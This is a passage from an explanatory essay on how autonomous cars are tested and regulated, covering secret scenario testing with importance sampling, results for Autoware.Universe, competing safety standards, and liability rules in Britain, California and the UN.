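Independent testers can keep their test situations secret so that developers cannot prepare the software for them. Liu and colleagues propose a similar method for testing cars without access to their software. It combines a set of known driving tasks with a search for unknown failures in simulated traffic.

The search makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for this, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters on real roads, and the simulator produces it in one of every ten. Each resulting crash then counts as only a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 100 dangerous cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated crash rate is

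(20 × 1/1,000) / 1,000 = 2 per 100,000 encounters

An ordinary simulation would need about a million encounters to produce the same 20 crashes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed six of the 14 driving tasks. A task counted as failed if any test case led to a collision in any of three runs. The system failed unprotected left turns with collisions in under 3% of cases, but it hit pedestrians in 79% of the cases where they crossed away from a crosswalk.

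In simulated traffic, Autoware.Universe crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers corrected after researchers reported it. These results are good evidence that outsiders can find failures that a system's developers have missed, but we can infer little from them about Waymo's cars, which are much more mature.

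A simulator can produce new combinations of the traffic it models, but a mattress on the road will not appear unless somebody adds one. Regulators could find more varied tests in other companies' incidents. A police traffic break that confused one company's cars could become a secret test for its competitors, at least until the details became public.

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1% of a given population of situations, testers must run it through 299 randomly chosen situations from that population without a failure. Nobody can randomly sample the situations that designers have overlooked, so the 1% limit applies only to the population that the testers sampled. Testers also need new situations after each round, because developers will correct the failures that the tests reveal.

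Good test results alone do not establish validity or soundness. Two errors can cancel out, as in Rakow's example of a car that is wrong about another car's colour but still makes the right choice. Testers who set up the scene know what was really there, so they can recognise such luck by checking the car's recorded beliefs. Secret tests combined with full recordings therefore provide better evidence about individual decisions than either does alone.

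### A better average or the standard of a competent driver

People who accept the average as the standard can point to the injuries that driverless cars prevent. At Waymo's reported rates, human drivers would have about 310 more injury crashes per 100 million miles than Waymo's cars. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the human record.

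Others think the average human driver is a poor standard, as in the Streetsblog USA headline *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Scanlon and colleagues also distinguish whether automated cars improve on present traffic from what people should expect of them. They describe an attempt to estimate crash rates for a model driver who is "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious". Such estimates are difficult because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

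Even a very good average safety record would not excuse every decision. A person who has driven safely for 30 years must still stop for a school bus, and crashes avoided elsewhere do not protect the children crossing in front of it. If a system has a duty to respond as a competent driver would, that duty applies in every situation, including those nobody specified.

The two standards give different results in the Cruise collision. If Exponent's judgements are right, the first impact probably did not breach the duty, but driving on afterwards did. The crash would count once in the average whether or not the car had dragged the pedestrian.

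A strict duty could also lead to injuries, because if regulators grounded a whole fleet whenever one car did worse than a competent driver, more people would travel with human drivers. Regulators can reduce this risk by restricting a fleet only where it fails, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. They can then use the fleet's average performance to decide whether it should operate at all, and the duty to decide where it may drive and what its maker must correct.

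### Rules in Britain, California and the United Nations

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines both standards. It requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. They could carry out the validity and soundness checks described above.

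California's rules of April 2026 add ways to respond to individual failures. If a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, regardless of the fleet's average performance or whether anyone was hurt. The officer doesn't need to know why the car made its decision, so the notice doesn't establish the cause of the failure.

The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 applies the competent-driver standard to individual systems. Manufacturers must support their application with a safety case and monitor the system in service. Approval authorities will therefore also have to judge whether test results apply to situations outside the tests.

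| Rules | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California's rules of April 2026 | Compliance with traffic law and the conditions of the permit | Adopted, with police notices possible since July 2026 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | At least the performance of a competent driver | Adopted in June 2026, with entry into force expected in early 2027 |

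### Who answers for a decision nobody specified

A company that puts driverless cars on public roads knows that they will meet situations missing from the specification. It chooses to deploy them anyway, and it decides how much testing to do, how fast the cars drive and what they do when uncertain. It can be responsible for those choices even if it could not have predicted the particular event, and even if neither the passenger nor the engineers chose what the car did.

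The British law largely follows this reasoning. An authorised company answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. On journeys without such a person, a licensed operator has further duties. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person does not have to prove which line of software or missing requirement caused the crash.

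In California, a police notice goes to the company, but an injured person who sues usually has to show negligence or a defective product. Records of the system's decisions matter more in such a lawsuit, because the company holds most of the evidence. The UN regulation covers vehicle approval and leaves compensation and punishment to national law.

Compensation and punishment call for different evidence. It is reasonable for a company or its insurer to pay for an injury that no competent developer could have prevented, because the company profits from the service and can spread the cost. Punishing someone for the same injury would be harder to justify. A manager who hid a known failure or misled a regulator would deserve punishment even if nobody had foreseen the car's decision. Cruise's staff, for example, had time after the crash to consider what to tell California about the second movement.
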